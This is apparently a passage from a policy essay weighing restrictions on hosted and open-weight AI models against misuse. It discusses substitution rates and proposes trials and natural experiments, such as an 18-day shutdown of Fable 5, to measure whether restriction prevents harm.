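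The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and objects to restriction "without governed alternatives". A monitored cloud service with subsidised access would count as such an alternative, as would a trusted-user gate for the people it admits. Gomes's argument is much stronger against a blanket refusal than against a programme that admits the hospital engineer. It is also stronger against restricting ordinary abilities, where a ban would deprive many people of a useful tool, than against restricting a narrow skill such as making a pathogen more infectious.

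Restricting open-weight models would remove the substitute for the hosted model, if it worked. In the example with 1,000 attempts, the hosted model's controls would then prevent all 800 harmful attempts instead of 320. But every capable developer in every country would have to comply, because a single release supplies everyone. Current American policy instead adds caution where a provider can already see and stop misuse, because the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain hosted models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't yet cover open-source ones.

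### Evidence that could settle the argument

Most of the disagreement is about *r*, the share of blocked attackers who switch to a substitute, and *q*, how well the substitute serves them. Nobody has good figures for either. Tests of model ability give only a rough idea of *q*, because they measure how well a model performs alone rather than how much it helps a particular person.

A randomized trial could measure that difference. Researchers could give all participants the same harmless stand-in for an attack, such as breaking into a practice network, and randomly assign each person a hosted model with safeguards, an unrestricted hosted model, the best open-weight model, or no model. If the open-weight group did as well as the unrestricted group, restriction would be preventing little. If it did much worse, the hosted model's controls would be justified even though substitutes exist.

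Providers could estimate *r* by tracking what happens after they close an account. Security companies often recognise a hacking group by its servers and code, and could look for signs that the group continued with an open-weight model. If the group's attacks seemed to stop or became cruder, that would be evidence in favour of restriction. The attack on Taiwan shows that some attackers use open tools, but not whether a hosted model had refused them first.

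Testing the argument about time requires different data. For every flaw that approved defenders find, someone would need to record when the developer fixed it, when most users installed the fix, and when an open-weight model could first exploit it. The defenders' head start protected people if most installations came before that last date; otherwise, it uncovered many flaws but added little safety.

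Gomes's claim about displacement can also be tested. The US government's order that took Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June 2026 created a natural experiment, because honest users had to find alternatives. Records from cloud companies and download sites could show how many moved to open-weight models and how many came back. If many stayed away, even a short restriction would have reduced how much use providers can see. If nearly all returned, honest users would seem to prefer a supervised service when they can get one, and attackers would make up a larger share of those who leave for good.
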